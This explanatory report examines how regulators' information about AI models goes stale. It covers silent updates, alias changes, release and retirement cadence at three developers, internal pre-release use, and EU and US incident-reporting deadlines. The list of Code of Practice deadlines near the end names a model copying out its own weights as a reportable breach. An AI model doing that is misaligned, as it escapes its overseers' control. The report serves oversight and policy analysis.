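# Regulatory information lag and the pace of AI model releases

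## How information about an AI system reaches a regulator

Regulatory information lag is the time between a change or event in an AI system and the moment a regulator has a usable account of it. Companies that develop large AI models release, alter and retire them within weeks or months, while the laws that govern those companies rely mostly on documents, such as an assessment published when a model is released, a quarterly summary sent to the authorities, or an accident report due within a set number of days. Here, "filing" means any report, notice or assessment that a company must give a regulator or publish. A filing can be accurate but describe a version of the system that is no longer in use.

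A regulator's own findings can go out of date in the same way, as happened in Canada. In April 2023 the federal privacy regulator opened an investigation of OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, after a complaint that it had collected and used someone's personal information without consent. The privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined a month later. They chose to examine GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models that ran ChatGPT at the time, and tested both in a laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The findings came out on 6 May 2026. By then OpenAI had told the regulators that it had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The regulators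 did not assess any later model, though they considered the privacy measures that OpenAI had introduced for its newer ones.

Some of the findings remained useful. The regulators concluded that OpenAI had scraped personal information from the web too broadly, and a conclusion about how a company gathers its data can still apply after a model is replaced. The federal regulator even counted the retirement in OpenAI's favour, because OpenAI had trained the retired models without the newer protections. The laboratory results had become more outdated. Investigators had found, for instance, that GPT-3.5 gave no sources for its answers, but OpenAI had since added a web search that cites them.

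### What a filing describes

Strictly, a model is a set of weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the program turns an input into an output. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. OpenAI tells customers that snapshots let them "lock in a specific version of the model". An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot without the user changing anything. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a new model behind the alias chat-latest on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026.

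An AI model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. The AI company Anthropic uses claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same form but refers to a fixed snapshot, because the company changed its convention between the two, as its *Model IDs and versioning* explains. A regulator who finds one of these names in a filing has to know the convention to tell whether it identifies a fixed version.

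Users interact with a deployed system rather than the model alone. In that system, the provider has combined the model with standing instructions (the "system prompt"), filters that block some requests and answers, routing software that decides where each request goes, and tools such as web search. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that providers make after release by whether they occur in the weights, in the surrounding system, or at the surface, where the chat application may differ from the interface that programmers use. It defines a silent update as a change in the system or its behaviour that the provider does not disclose with a named version and a date.

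Each of these parts can change while the model's name stays the same. If the name is an alias, the weights can change. Anthropic fixes the weights for each of its model identifiers, but warns that it may still update the request router, the safety filters and the rules for sampling words, and that these updates occasionally change behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later repaired a fault that had impaired their understanding of images. It announced the repair, kept the names and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. Because of the repair, a test of image understanding from 23 September was out of date by the 26th. Tools can change too. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew GPT-5.5 Instant's "canvas" feature for writing and coding when it revised the model's style in May 2026.

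*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways such changes can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the identifier still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it serves that model. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the identifier. Either can end what Facchini calls the audit's temporal validity, the period during which its result accurately describes what the identifier returns. A reader cannot tell from the audit document that this period has ended.

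A regulator might hope to compare the system now in service with the one in the safety report. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine companies that sell access to their models and found none that published enough for an outsider to do this. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, for example, refers to gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking but does not link them to the dated snapshots customers can call, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall used only public documents and ordinary customer access, so a regulator with legal powers might learn more by asking the companies.

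### Four channels

Information about AI systems reaches regulators in four main ways, and each produces a different kind of staleness.

The most detailed information a regulator receives about an AI system is the report filed at release. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes the most capable models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and a 2025 Code of Practice sets out how their providers can show that they comply. By the time such a model goes on the market, a provider that follows the code gives the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, a report on the evaluations and safeguards for that version (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The report is most accurate on the day of release.

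Periodic reports are due at regular intervals, regardless of what happens in between. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to send regulators a quarterly summary of the risks from using their own models internally. If a company alters a system the day after it files, the change might not be reported for three months.

Event-triggered reports are due within a fixed time after an incident or a change. They are in principle the fastest compulsory filings, but they depend on someone at the company recognising that an event has occurred and that it must be reported.

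The remaining channel is a regulator's request for information. European authorities that supervise high-risk systems can demand documentation, datasets and, under certain conditions, source code, and the AI Office has similar powers over the makers of the most capable models. The answers can be current and detailed, but an official must first have a reason to ask. Outsiders often supply that reason. Gardhouse and colleagues list citizens' complaints, whistleblowers, alerts from a panel of scientific experts, and complaints from firms that build products on someone else's model. The Canadian investigation began with one person's complaint.

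Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act relies too heavily on what companies report before a product reaches the market. They focus on AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many actions with little supervision, whose risks change as users give them new tools and permissions. Authorities may then hold information that was accurate when the company sent it but misses the behaviour that matters most. They base this argument on the structure of the Act and do not count how many filings have become outdated. Their argument is consistent with what providers publish about changing tools and filters after release.

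### Where the delay enters

An ordinary software fault makes the stages easy to follow, because the company later published the dates. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming assistant, to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning from the session once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn, and the assistant began to lose track of why it had done things. The underlying models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, kept their names, and programmers who used them directly through the API saw no fault. The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers looking for it, who needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April. Anthropic published its full explanation, *An update on recent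 Claude Code quality reports*, on 23 April, four weeks after the change and thirteen days after the repair.

A company can take weeks to notice a problem even when it has a strong incentive to do so. Users complained throughout, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. Two other changes, to the default amount of reasoning and to the system prompt, were affecting different users on different dates.

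The company must next decide whether the change is reportable. This one degraded the quality of code, and it probably would not have counted as a safety incident under any of the laws above. Harder cases depend on whether a change is material, meaning large enough under a given rule to require a new assessment or filing, and the rules leave much of that judgement to the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider reassesses a model when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety justification no longer holds. In California and New York, large developers write their own criteria for when a modified model needs a new disclosure. The paper gives the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains a little every day through February while connecting it to new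 tools. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, yet the company may have classed each step as minor.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, find a similar gap in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as some medical software. The Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Retraining a system or redesigning its interface can fall outside that definition and still change how much a doctor should trust the output. Because a stream of trivial notices would overload the people who have to read them, Ferrario and Hatherley do not conclude that companies should announce every change. If they are right, some test of which changes matter is unavoidable, and the dispute is over who sets the threshold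 and whether anyone checks how the company applies it.

Filing takes further time, and legal deadlines usually cover only this part, because they normally run from the company's discovery of the event. Anthropic's engineers found their bug more than a week after it appeared. If Anthropic had been required to report the bug within 15 days of discovery, a report filed on time could have reached a regulator a week or more after the repair.

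Last, the regulator has to read the filing and act on it. The AI Office had about 125 staff in six units in late 2025. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice thought the safety unit alone needed 100. Gardhouse and colleagues put the office's base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the British government's AI Security Institute, which recruits from the same small pool. If officials must use coercion, the Commission also needs help from national authorities. Fairness to the company also takes time. In the Canadian case, the regulators published their findings two years after the last laboratory test. In between, they issued preliminary findings, met OpenAI and considered its reply. OpenAI described the new measures in that reply, and it had applied them only to later models.

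### Old evidence and old law

People have long complained that law trails technology, and the EU's AI Act is an example. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, it entered into force in August 2024, and in June 2026 EU lawmakers postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. David Collingridge gave the classic account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that when a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time people do, the technology is hard to change.

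Information lag is a narrower problem that would remain even under a well-drafted, up-to-date statute. Facchini attributes it to the evidence rather than to a slow regulator. For example, New York City's law on automated hiring tools covers such tools in general, so it does not go out of date when one model replaces another. But the bias audit that an employer commissions under the law measures one system on one occasion and serves as evidence for up to a year. Collingridge assumed that knowledge of a technology accumulates as the technology matures, but part of what is known about a hosted AI model goes out of date whenever the provider changes the system.

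### Models that never leave the company

All four channels work less well for a model that a company uses only internally. AI developers run their own models to write code, analyse data and speed up research, often with fewer safeguards than customers get and with wider access to company systems. Kwon and Casper explain that outsiders see little of this because internal models never reach a market, where users would report problems, researchers would test the models, journalists would write about them and competitors would look for weaknesses. Internal models also lack a release cycle. Customers want stable versions, which pushes public products towards distinct releases, but employees can keep training an internal system on the company's own code, link it to other systems or copy it into several variants, with no launch date that requires anyone to assess what has changed.

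Kwon and Casper compared the European rules, the California and New York laws and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as of January 2026. Lawmakers had designed all of them, to varying degrees, around a product that a company finishes, assesses and then releases. If a company never releases a model, the most detailed filing may never fall due. In the EU, the detailed report on a model is tied to its entry on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office would mainly receive the company's general description of its safety procedures. However, the EU AI Act treats supply for a company's "own use" as putting a system into service, and one of its recitals (explanatory paragraphs) treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. On that reading, most internal models fall under the Act and the detailed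 report might also fall due, but Kwon and Casper note that key boundaries remain untested.

The quarterly summaries in California and New York go further because they directly cover internal use. However, regulators receive them without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them. Both laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. Incident reports also cover internal models, but only after a failure, and they don't describe the normal operation that preceded it.

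The federal bill would let officials obtain code, training data and model weights, but they cannot request the weights of a system that nobody has disclosed. New York's law helps a little by requiring large developers to register, which tells the regulator which companies to ask but not which systems they run. Beyond that, much depends on employees willing to speak up. California's law protects some of them, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's.

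Companies have reason to keep this information confidential, because details of an unreleased model are valuable trade secrets. Kwon and Casper accept this but respond that other industries manage to share sensitive information with regulators. For example, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial protocols before testing begins. Kwon and Casper's evidence is the text of the laws, some of it newly enacted and one part only proposed. It shows where a regulator could fail to learn of an internal system, but not how often that has happened.

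## How often AI models are released, changed and retired

How quickly a filing goes out of date depends on how often the company changes the system it describes. According to their dated release notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each released a new general-purpose language model about every four weeks since 2025. They replace their most capable models less often. OpenAI and Anthropic have done so about every ten weeks, while Google once went nearly eight months without replacing its own.

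### Release dates at three companies

Those figures depend on what counts as a release. In the table below, a release is a day on which a company first offered customers a general-purpose language model of any size under a new name, including previews, so two models launched on the same day count once. The table leaves out models for speech, images, coding, biology or cybersecurity, versions that only use more computing on each answer, new dated editions of an existing model, and models that anyone can download. It also leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners.

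OpenAI's dates come from its changelog up to 5 November 2026. The date for GPT-6.2 comes from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a community tracker. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) start in August 2025. Google (2026) keeps a log for the Gemini API, which programmers use to call its models. Google's November 2026 dates and the date for Claude Fable 5.2, which Google also sells, come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

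| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | o3-mini (31 Jan), GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), GPT-4.1 (14 Apr), o3 and o4-mini (16 Apr) | Notes start in August | Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.0 Flash-Lite (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), 2.5 Flash (17 Apr), 2.5 Flash-Lite (17 Jun) |
| July–December 2025 | GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Haiku 4.5 (15 Oct), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov), 3 Flash (17 Dec) |
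| January–June 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17 Mar), GPT-5.5 (24 Apr) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Sonnet 5 (30 Jun) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 3.1 Flash-Lite (3 Mar), 3.5 Flash (19 May) |
| July–18 November 2026 | GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 Sep), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 Sep), GPT-6.1 Terra (26 Oct), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 Nov) | Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Sonnet 5.5 (28 Sep), Haiku 5.5 (7 Oct), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (21 Jul), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug), 3.8 Flash (2 Sep), 4 Argon (13 Oct), 4 Carbon (10 Nov), 4 Hydrogen (12 Nov), 4 Neon (18 Nov) |
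| Median gap | 28 days | 24 days | 29 days |

Each company happens to have 16 release days, with 15 gaps between them. The average gap is 44 days for OpenAI, 31 for Anthropic and 43 for Google. These averages are longer than the medians because a few long pauses raise them. OpenAI had no qualifying releases between April and August 2025, and Google had none between June and November. The table omits GPT-5.3 because it was released only in coding and chat versions, which OpenAI's retirement policy treats as specialised variants.

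A stricter count includes only flagships, meaning the most capable model that each company sells to everyone. OpenAI replaced its flagship seven times from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, with a median gap of 75 days. Anthropic replaced its flagship seven times from Opus 4.1 to Fable 5.2, with a median gap of 70 days. In Google's main line, Gemini 3.1 Pro came 93 days after Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon came 236 days after that, and Carbon came another 28 days later. Deciding which models are flagships takes some judgement. In May 2026 Google described Gemini 3.5 Flash as its most intelligent model for coding and for work done by agents, and counting it would split the 236-day gap in two.

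Google's busiest period for model releases was the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, counted Gemini 4 Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Google opened the four models to all API customers within 36 days, from 13 October to 18 November, so the seven-week figure presumably starts from an earlier, limited launch. Carbon, for example, led Artificial Analysis's ranking on 28 October, when only selected users had access, and its general release followed 13 days later. A regulator recording release dates therefore has to distinguish limited from general access.

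### The industry as a whole

An authority such as the EU's AI Office has to follow all of these companies at once. Between 18 November 2025 and 18 November 2026, at least one of the three released a new model on 34 separate days. The median gap between those days was nine days, and the longest was 50 days, from 17 December to 5 February.

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) counts releases by ten developers, including models that anyone can download. It puts the average gap between releases at 17.4 days in 2023, 6.6 in 2024 and 4.3 in 2025. Software compiled the count from one person's online tracker, and Keenable did not check the result, so it is only a rough guide. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for 116 of the 223 releases, about half, so if those three alone release something every nine days, one would expect a gap of roughly four or five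 days for all ten developers.

### Whether releases are accelerating

Together, the three companies have released models more often since the middle of 2025. The table lists nine company release days in the second half of 2025 (one every 20 days), twelve in the first half of 2026 (one every 15 days), and 19 from 1 July to 18 November 2026 (about one a week).

The evidence that releases are speeding up is weaker over a longer period. OpenAI and Google together had eight release days in the first half of 2025, more than in either of the next two half-years. Both companies sped up sharply only in the summer of 2026. Google did so deliberately, saying in July that it would release new models and updates almost monthly, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. Its median gap between releases was 63 days over the eight months up to 21 July and about three weeks afterwards.

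The release rate also depends on whether small models are counted. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google had released four versions of Flash, its quicker and cheaper line, between 19 May and 2 September. Its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, did not come out in that period, although chief executive Sundar Pichai had promised it for June. Google's release log still had no entry for it on 13 October, when Gemini 4 Argon was released. That summer was Google's fastest on record for model releases overall, but it fell within the company's longest gap between flagships.

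The flagships at the other two companies have not sped up much either. OpenAI's came 98, 28, 84, 50, 76, 56 and 75 days apart. The gap between Anthropic's fell from 111 days to 12 by June 2026, then rose to 84 and 69. Even for OpenAI's smaller models, the trend depends on which models are counted. OpenAI had nine release days in the first half of 2025 and at most seven in the first half of 2026 if the count includes every new text model in its changelog, including high-compute, coding, search and research versions.

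Keenable also measured how often a new model took first place on one index of benchmark scores. The average gap between new leaders, taken over the latest five, fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days a year later, then rose to 28 days by July 2026.

The acceleration since July 2026 is therefore mostly in the number of models on sale at once. Keeping an accurate list of what a company sells has become considerably harder for regulators, but they do not have to work much faster than before to know what the most capable system can do.

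### Changes under an unchanged name

Release dates don't show changes that a company makes to a model without renaming it. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its behaviour had changed substantially.

The longest public series of such changes comes from OpenAI's alias for the model in ChatGPT. Between February and October 2026, OpenAI recorded eight dates on which it introduced or moved that alias, first under names with version numbers and later as chat-latest. The median gap was 27 days. The last two gaps were longer, at 43 days (ending 6 August) and 62 days (ending 7 October), so the alias moved less often while OpenAI was releasing named models faster.

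Developers don't always move an alias to a new version when they release it. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI pointed five of its aliases, for speech, transcription and video models, to snapshots from the month before. It had released four of those snapshots on 15 December, so customers who used the aliases stayed on the older versions for another 29 days. Google waited 64 days after releasing Gemini 3 Pro before pointing its alias for the latest Pro model to it. But in May, it pointed its alias for the latest Flash model to Gemini 3.5 Flash on launch day. A regulator therefore can't tell from the release date in a filing when most users started to receive the new version.

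Some changes repair faults in released models. On 13 March 2026, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the model handled image inputs and told customers they didn't need to do anything. The September repair to GPT-6 Sol and Luna came even sooner after release.

A developer can also deliberately offer two models under one name. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had Claude Opus 4.8 answer questions on some topics where it considered Fable's abilities too easy to misuse. Anthropic suspended all access to Fable three days after the launch and restored it 19 days later, on 1 July. A count of releases would not show the substitution or the suspension.

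Google goes furthest, because it keeps a model's name working after withdrawing the model. On 8 October 2026 it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been available for 56 days. Requests for Gemini 3 Pro had gone to its successor since 9 March, 111 days after the model's release. This is the product drift that Facchini describes, and a programmer who wrote one of these names into an application would have no reason to expect the change.

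Google is also withdrawing Gemini 4 Argon. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Google's announcement of Neon on 18 November left Argon out of its list of Gemini 4 models. Google announced the withdrawal on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's log. That was 49 days after Google opened Argon to API customers as its most capable model. From 15 December, Google will send requests for Argon to Carbon. Google says that existing applications will keep working, but that Carbon may spend longer reasoning on hard tasks, which can raise the cost and slow the reply.

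All of these are changes that companies chose to announce. Outside probes have picked up others that no company announced.

### Retirement

Once a company retires a model, outsiders can no longer test it through the ordinary service. A company may retire a model from different products on different dates. OpenAI told the Canadian privacy regulators that it had retired GPT-4 in April 2025. It evidently meant that it had removed the model from ChatGPT, because it kept selling GPT-4 to programmers, with a shutdown scheduled for 23 October 2026, more than five months after the regulators published their findings. Anthropic removed Opus 4.1 from its own applications in January 2026, 164 days after launch, but kept it available through the API for some months longer.

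OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants and image models. It may retire a preview with as little as two weeks' notice, and it reserves the right to move faster on any model for safety or legal reasons. GPT-5 got six months' notice, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. But on 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is 92 days' notice, about half the stated minimum, and OpenAI's list of shutdowns gives no reason.

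Models last longer than the pace of releases might suggest. OpenAI has set shutdown dates for seven of the generally available models it has released since January 2025: o3-mini, o4-mini, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 nano. The time from release to shutdown ranges from 380 to 640 days, with a median of 555 days, or about 18 months. Newer models with no shutdown date yet could change that median. Previews have much shorter lives. Forty-six days after releasing the GPT-4.5 preview, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw it.

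Google's retirement dates are harder to predict. An older edition of Google Cloud's *Model versions* gave June 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google kept the model available past that date, and on 18 September it told customers that its 2.5 models would stay available "until further notice". On 2 November, 45 days later, it announced that it would send requests for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by then been available for about 17 months since its stable release. Customers had about four weeks' notice of the actual date.

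In *When the Model Retires*, Hyungjin Lukas Kim (2026) studied how application developers respond when a model is retired. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for code changes that moved programs off retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models. The search returned 22,555 changes in 17,703 projects from 2024 to 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement, and 3,933 of those concerned models that the provider had already shut down. Kim estimates that developers made 82% of the genuine moves after the shutdown date. The typical move came 39 days after the shutdown, although the provider had usually announced the shutdown months earlier.

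This doesn't mean that 82% of applications broke. Two people coded a sample of 300 changes by hand. Of the genuine moves made after shutdown, they judged that 40% were repairs to a working product and 45% were planned changes that mentioned no fault. Most of the rest tidied up lists. Some developers had probably stopped using the model earlier and cleaned up their code later. Only 62% of the matched changes were real moves away from a retired model, and Kim corrected the estimates for this. The study covers public code and misses developers who never moved, so it cannot give the rate for banks or hospitals.

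Developers seem less likely to move off a model or service late when they get longer notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and gave between 60 and 114 days in the cases Kim studied. Developers were late in 89% of their moves away from Anthropic's models, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for the Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants, 13% of the moves were late. Kim's statistical model implies that each doubling of the notice period cuts the odds of a late move by roughly 60%.

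That estimate is somewhat uncertain. Users of GPT-4's image preview had about six months' notice, yet 97% of the moves away from it came late. Unlike in the other cases, leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code and not just changing a model's name, which may have pushed developers to plan ahead. Across the 13 retirements that Kim could compare directly, the link between notice and lateness fell just short of statistical significance.

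Kim's findings matter for regulators because the law often treats the developer of an application as a second source of information about the model inside it. Many of these developers did not act on a retirement the provider had publicly announced. In 94% of the moves, the developer had to edit the program because the model's name was written into the code. Only 4.5% of the matched changes mentioned testing whether the new model behaved like the old one. About 8% of the genuine moves involved a failure the application had hidden from its users, including one case where a program for identifying dogs had answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

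When a model is shut down, requests to it produce an error that somebody may notice. When Google instead sends a request to another model, the application keeps running, and its developer may not know that the answers now come from a system they never tested. OpenAI publishes each model's shutdown date in a machine-readable form, so developers could check for retirements automatically, but they would have to set this up, and it would not detect other changes to models.

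### Use inside the company before release

AI companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else can. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. An early version was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, 42 days before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic then gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) takes these dates from Anthropic's own documents.

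Someone reading only Anthropic's public release notes would not have known this. The company released no models between Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February and Opus 4.7 on 16 April. That 58-day gap is the second longest in its release sequence, and Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally for most of it. The general public first got a model of the same class with Fable 5 on 9 June, 105 days after the internal use began.

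The time that models spend in internal use and testing before release varies, and it is known for few models. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues could establish only that METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models, had access for three weeks before launch, and they note that internal testing may have started earlier. They think the internal period has generally shortened, but this is based on few cases. They also expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because a release would help competitors. This reluctance would lengthen the internal period again.

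The internal version can also differ from the one customers later receive. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept "helpful only" versions without the usual safeguards and used one to measure how much the model could help people with virology lab work. A safety report on the released product may therefore describe a more restricted system than the one employees had been using for weeks.

### Intervals for measuring lag

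Dividing a reporting delay by the interval between versions shows how many versions behind a filing is likely to be. A fair interval for a major release (a new flagship) is 70 days, which is close to the medians for OpenAI and Anthropic. For a minor update, it is 28 days, which is consistent with how often new models of any size arrive and how often OpenAI's chat alias changes. For retirement, it is about 18 months from release, based on OpenAI's shutdown dates, though Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted 56 days.

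## What AI laws require developers to report, and by when

Two sets of AI-specific reporting rules already apply to the leading developers: the European Union's AI Act, which has covered makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026. A third, New York's RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Where these laws or the EU's Code of Practice set a deadline in days for the first report of an incident, it is at most 15 days. The laws differ much more in what counts as an incident, when the reporting period starts, and which changes to a system a company has to report.

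### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk based on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide on loans, and AI that controls safety in transport or robot-assisted surgery. Article 73 requires the provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the product safety regulator) of the country where they happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

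The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or a hospital. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider that lacks the full facts may send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authority before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

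The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*. Neither American state law sets a time limit for the regulator's response.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, but it covers few systems or none because EU lawmakers voted that summer to postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which contain those rules. The sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An authority that tried to enforce Article 73 today would have to explain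 how a system can be high-risk before the classification rules take effect.

Some systems will remain exempt after those dates. If a high-risk system was put on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies only once the provider makes "significant changes" to its design. According to one of the regulation's recitals, if a single unit was lawfully sold before the date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design would therefore have no duty to report incidents under Article 73. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

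Providers of some other AI systems report incidents under older laws. If a provider of a listed high-risk system already reports under equivalent EU rules, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. The same applies to medical devices, so a death involving diagnostic software would be reported to the authorities under medical device law. The 2026 amendments also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules and required the Commission to add matching requirements, including incident reporting, to machinery law by August 2028.

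The amendments also changed who receives some of the reports. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office now supervises that system, with exceptions that include law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also supervises AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in these groups report incidents to the AI Office within the same 2, 10 or 15 days. The AI Office must promptly inform the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. For an American company with a representative in Dublin, that would be an Irish authority, even if the harm occurred in Poland.

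From 2 December 2027, certain organisations that use listed high-risk systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using them, notify the authority of the results, and update the assessment if relevant elements change during use. In late 2026 the Commission was still collecting comments on the assessment template, with a deadline of 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Updates depend on deployers noticing changes, and Kim's study of retired models gives reason to doubt that they will, since most of the developers it covered acted only after a shutdown that the provider had announced months before.

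### The most capable models in the EU

A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so the main reporting duties for products like ChatGPT apply to the underlying model. The first can fall due before the model exists. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for a general-purpose model with systemic risk, or within two weeks of when "it becomes known that it will be met" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Notice is due this early because companies plan large training runs and allocate the computing power in advance, so they know before training ends that they will cross the threshold, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that the model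 poses no systemic risk. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk.

Article 55 requires providers of these models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Providers report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does for companies that have signed it, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

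Under the code's Measure 9.3, the clock starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A first report is due within:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying out its own weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

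The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a form for these reports that follows the code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert. The AI Office can also request more information, as the Commission did in November 2026 when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been.

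The code's other main filing is the Model Report, which covers evaluations and safeguards and is due at release. Measure 7.7 allows a delay of up to 15 working days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report at once. When a company has to update the report, it must finish within a "reasonable" time of learning of the reason. If the reason is a change the company chose to make, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must give the AI Office access within five working days of confirming the update. Measure 7.6 also requires an updated report at least every six months on each company's most capable models. This requirement doesn't apply if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it on the market within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed.

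These reports are not public. Signatories publish summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

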